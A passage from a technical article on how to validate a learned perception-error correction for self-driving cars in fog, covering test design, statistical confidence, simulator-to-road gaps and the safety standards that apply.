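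The simplest fixed margin subtracts a constant, such as 10 m, from every reading of the distance ahead. For steering, moving away from one edge means moving towards the other, so testers can subtract the module's average bias instead. A learned bound should outperform both by being narrow when the module works well and wide when it doesn't. The published completion times give some reason to doubt this. For each controller on the two curved tracks, the correction added the same amount of time in every weather condition in which the car finished safely. For example, it added 3.2% to the simplified geometric controller's time on the left curve, both in the worst fog and under a clear sky. A fixed margin would produce the same pattern. Completion time may be too crude a measure to show the difference, but only the missing comparison with a fixed margin could settle this.

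Comparing the corrected car with a slower one is fair only if both lose the same amount of time. The correction added 2.8% to travel time on average, the same as driving at 19.5 m/s instead of 20. With braking of 8 m/s², that shortens the stopping distance from 25 m to 23.7 m, which is little help if the module places the vehicle ahead 10 m too far away. A car could instead slow down only in fog. If a tenth of its driving time is in fog, it can take 28% longer there for the same average delay. It would then drive at 15.6 m/s in fog and stop within 15.3 m, nearly 10 m shorter than before. For braking, this simple rule could rival the correction if the car can recognise fog.

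Each version should drive the same scenarios with the same traffic. *Fail2Drive* (2026) uses pairs of routes that have the same location and traffic and differ by one deliberate change. With paired runs, testers can count the scenarios the correction fixes separately from those it breaks. In the CARLA experiment, the correction fixed 33 scenarios and broke none, but only nine were safe without it. Even if those nine were a random sample, the result would be compatible with a correction that breaks up to 28% of safe scenarios.

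### Measuring safety and unnecessary intervention

Testers should report lane departures and collisions separately, and give the impact speed of each collision. When failures are rare, near misses add information. Testers can measure them by the smallest distance to the lane edge and the shortest time to collision, which is the gap divided by the closing speed.

A corrected car may safely take a different path from a recorded human drive, so similarity to that drive does not measure safety. *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (2026) therefore reports similarity and safety separately. When the controller's computing time was limited to 30 ms, its relative score for safety and traffic rules hardly changed, but its score for following the recorded drive got worse, so a combined score would have made the driving look less safe.

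For unnecessary intervention, a simulator allows a direct measurement, because it knows the true state $x(t)$. At each time step, testers can compare the corrected command with the one that the same controller would give for the true state:

$$I(t) = g(h^*(\hat{x}(t))) - g(h^*(x(t)))$$

In the earlier braking example, the corrected car brakes at 6.7 m/s² when a perfect reading of 40 m would call for 5.0 m/s², so the excess is 1.7 m/s². If the true distance is 30 m, the correction has only undone the module's error and $I$ is zero. A negative $I$ means the car brakes too gently, which is unsafe. Miao and colleagues chose completion time partly because the same manoeuvre happens at different moments in different runs, which makes commands hard to compare between runs. Calculating the corrected command and the one a perfect reading would produce within the same run avoids this problem.

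Completion time is a poor measure of harsh braking. Suppose a car at 20 m/s brakes at 8 m/s² for one second, then takes four seconds to return to its original speed. It falls 20 m behind, which adds one second to the drive. A 2.8% increase in a one-minute drive is 1.7 seconds, so the car could brake at emergency strength on an empty road once in every such drive.

Completion time also doesn't reveal abrupt steering. In the earlier example of a car that switches between 8° left and 8° right at every step, the wheels turn at 160° per second. Peak deceleration, steering rate and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) would reveal such behaviour. *Cam2Sim* (2026) measures steering jitter and the share of the drive that the car spends outside its permitted corridor. Only finished drives have a completion time, so the 2.8% leaves out the 12 scenarios that the correction failed to make safe,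 including any harsh braking in them.

### How much a small test can establish

The correction recovered 33 of 45 unsafe scenarios, or 73%. If the 45 were a random sample of some larger set, the Wilson interval, a standard method for proportions, would give the plausible range of the true recovery rate:

$$\frac{\hat{p} + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

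With $\hat{p} = 33/45$, $n = 45$ and $z = 1.96$ for 95% confidence, the interval runs from 59% to 84%.

But the scenarios aren't a random sample, because Miao and colleagues picked weather in which the module failed. They also aren't 45 independent tests, because they combine five kinds of weather, three tracks and three controllers. A real car has only one controller. The same formula gives 20% to 64% for Pure Pursuit, which recovered 6 of 15 scenarios, and 80% to 100% for the simplified geometric controller, which recovered all 15. These ranges don't overlap, so the combined figure doesn't describe either one.

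A release decision depends more on how often the corrected car fails than on how many known failures it avoids. The earlier calculation for a test without failures also works for whole drives. If the car completes $n$ independent drives safely, its failure rate per drive is, with 95% confidence, at most

$$p \leq 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

After 300 drives, the limit is about 1%. For an owner who makes two drives a day, that would still allow about seven failures a year.

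The drives also have to be independent and representative. If the testers made all 300 on ten foggy days, and the density of the fog largely determined whether the car failed, they would have closer to ten independent tests than 300, and the limit for ten tests is 26%. Repeating one simulated scenario with small random changes has the same problem. Engineers who adjust the bound after a failure need new drives to test it, as with any held-out test.

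Road testing alone is impractical for very rare events. If human drivers had one fatal crash per 100 million km, showing that a car is no worse would take about 300 million km without a fatal crash. A hundred cars averaging 50 km/h day and night would need nearly seven years to drive that far. Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, likewise put the requirement at hundreds of millions of kilometres, and note that a software change can require new evidence.

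### Searching for harmful errors with a learned model

Testers can use a learned error model to find dangerous cases faster than they would by random driving. The model takes in the true scene and produces detections with the kinds of mistakes a particular detector makes. Sadeghi and colleagues' search for harmful errors, described earlier, started by deleting vehicles from what the planner received. In *EMPERROR*, Hanselmann, Doll and colleagues (2024) instead learned the errors from real data. These errors included phantom objects, duplicate detections and mistakes that affect several neighbouring objects at once.

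Their model describes the errors in each scene with hidden variables, each with a mean and a standard deviation. Changing these variables changes the detections. The search starts at the means and takes up to 100 small steps, each changing the variables so that the planned path passes closer to another object. No variable may move more than a chosen number of standard deviations from its mean.

The researchers imitated three camera-based detectors on scenes from the nuScenes data set and tested a planner that had learned from human driving. The table shows the share of scenes in which the planned path hit another object within three seconds.

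| Detector | Real detections | Typical modelled errors | Search within 1 standard deviation | Search within 3 standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DETR3D | 3.40% | 3.56% | 4.27% | 5.88% |
| BEVFormer | 3.20% | 3.36% | 4.47% | 6.20% |
| StreamPETR | 3.40% | 3.58% | 4.77% | 6.28% |

The values in the first two columns are close, so the model is a reasonable substitute for the detectors in this test. Compared with typical modelled errors, the widest search raised the collision rate by 65% to 85%. The harmful errors often made the planner brake or accelerate suddenly in stationary traffic, and they were no larger than the real errors of DETR3D, the detector used for this check.

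The search shows that ordinary-looking errors can cause a collision, but not how often they would. An error of three standard deviations may be plausible for one variable, but many variables are much less likely to move together in the most harmful direction. The test was also open-loop, meaning the car never followed the plan, so later readings could not correct it.

For lane keeping, testers could replace the perception module in the closed loop with a similar error model. It would output a few numbers instead of images, so each simulated drive would be very fast. If they allow only readings for which the bound contains the true state, any failure must come from another broken assumption, such as the risk ordering, which is doubtful for steering. If they also allow readings for which the bound misses the true state, they can find out how many misses in a row the car tolerates. The error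 model has to reproduce runs of similar errors. Testers should train it on different drives from those used for the bound, because otherwise it may have the same gaps.

### From the simulator to the road

Simulator tests can give false confidence if the simulator is easier than reality, or false alarms if it is harder. *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco, 2025) found both problems in tests of one small car, comparing real drives with a full simulation and two intermediate methods. In one, the real car drove on simulated sensor data. In the other, called mixed reality, the car used its real sensors, and software added simulated objects to their data.

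The car used either a lidar-based system with separate modules or a single network that turned camera images into commands. On an easy course, every run succeeded. The table shows the failures elsewhere.

| System and course | Real | Simulated | Real car, simulated sensors | Mixed reality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lidar, harder course | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Camera, harder course | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
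| Camera, unfamiliar room | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | Not tested | 3 of 3 |

When the researchers gave the lidar system the true positions of the obstacles, all eight real runs and all eight simulated ones succeeded. Perception errors had therefore caused the real failures, and the simulator hadn't reproduced those errors. A bound fitted to that simulator's data would have been too narrow for the real car, and testing it in the same simulator wouldn't have revealed the mistake. Miao and colleagues' correction has so far been tested only this way, with both the fitting and the driving in CARLA.

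More realistic images seem to help. In preliminary tests, *Cam2Sim* reconstructed scenes from real recordings. A driving system failed every run in an ordinary simulator but completed every run with the reconstructed images, and its path was closer to the real one.

Simulations can also make estimates from a limited number of real drives more precise. *Sim2Val* (2025) recreated events from a real car's road tests by replaying two seconds of the log and then letting the driving software control the simulated car for eight. Measures such as the average distance from the lane centre correlated highly between road and simulator. Testers can use such a correlation to adjust the road result if simulations show that the events they happened to test on the road were easier or harder than average. When the simulator explains half the variation between real events, running many simulations narrows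 the estimate about as much as doubling the number of real events. However, a correlation measured in clear weather may not hold in fog.

The 2026 review by Lambertenghi and colleagues suggests that evidence of this kind is scarce. Only 34 of the 235 studies it covers report safety outcomes such as collisions. Three tested lane detectors, and three used chambers with artificial rain, fog or spray. A useful next step for a corrected lane-keeping system would be to test it with the real camera in fog, using mixed-reality or closed-track driving and starting with the scenarios that came closest to failure in simulation.

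### What standards and rules require

A camera that works as designed may still be unable to see through fog, and an analysis of component faults would miss this hazard. ISO 21448, the standard on the "safety of the intended functionality", covers such cases. *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes the standard's subject as hazards from "correct but inadequate function". Manufacturers have to identify where the system falls short and which conditions trigger the problem, then modify the system if the risk is too high. They also have to look for unsafe scenarios that nobody has thought of. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) does this by generating layouts in a simulator. According to *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025), manufacturers must also monitor cars in use, for example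 to check the estimate they made at release of the remaining risk.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, adds requirements for machine learning. According to *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025), these include requirements for the quality and coverage of training and test data, and for monitoring the system's behaviour at runtime. The paper also finds that ISO/PAS 8800 doesn't fully address systems that adapt during use, which would include a bound that updates itself on the road. UL 4600 covers the overall safety case, a structured argument that the vehicle is acceptably safe, with evidence for each claim.

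The United Nations adopted its first global rules for fully automated driving on 24 June 2026, as Global Technical Regulation No. 26 and a parallel regulation for vehicle approval, No. 185. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that manufacturers need a safety case and a safety management system. The rules also require virtual, track and real-world testing, but GlobalAutoRegs, a site that follows vehicle regulation, notes that they rely less on strict pass/fail tests than on the safety case, the management system and monitoring of vehicles in service. They apply to systems that perform the entire driving task, which excludes lane-keeping functions that depend on a human driver.

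A learned bound can supply part of the evidence that these documents require.

| Requirement | What the bound can supply | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Find conditions that trigger unsafe behaviour | Size of the error in each recorded condition | Conditions absent from the log |
| Reduce the risk | The correction itself, with closed-loop results | Proof that the correction suits steering as well as braking |
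| Show that the data are adequate | Number of independent drives per condition, and coverage on separate drives | Evidence that the mix of conditions matches actual use |
| Monitor the system at runtime | Warnings when the set is very wide or contains no safe state | Detection of a set that is narrow but wrong |
| Estimate the remaining risk | Probability that the bound fails during a drive | Probability that such a failure leads to a crash |
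| Monitor cars in service | A predicted miss rate to check | The true state, which most customers' cars can't measure |

An assessor should therefore reject the claim that "the correction makes the car safe in fog" and ask for a narrower one that specifies the fog density, roads, speeds and controller, and gives the number of independent closed-loop drives and failures. The manufacturer would also have to explain how it will detect, after release, whether the bound misses more often than predicted. The specially equipped fleet cars suggested earlier could provide that check if they also drive in the fog that the claim covers.
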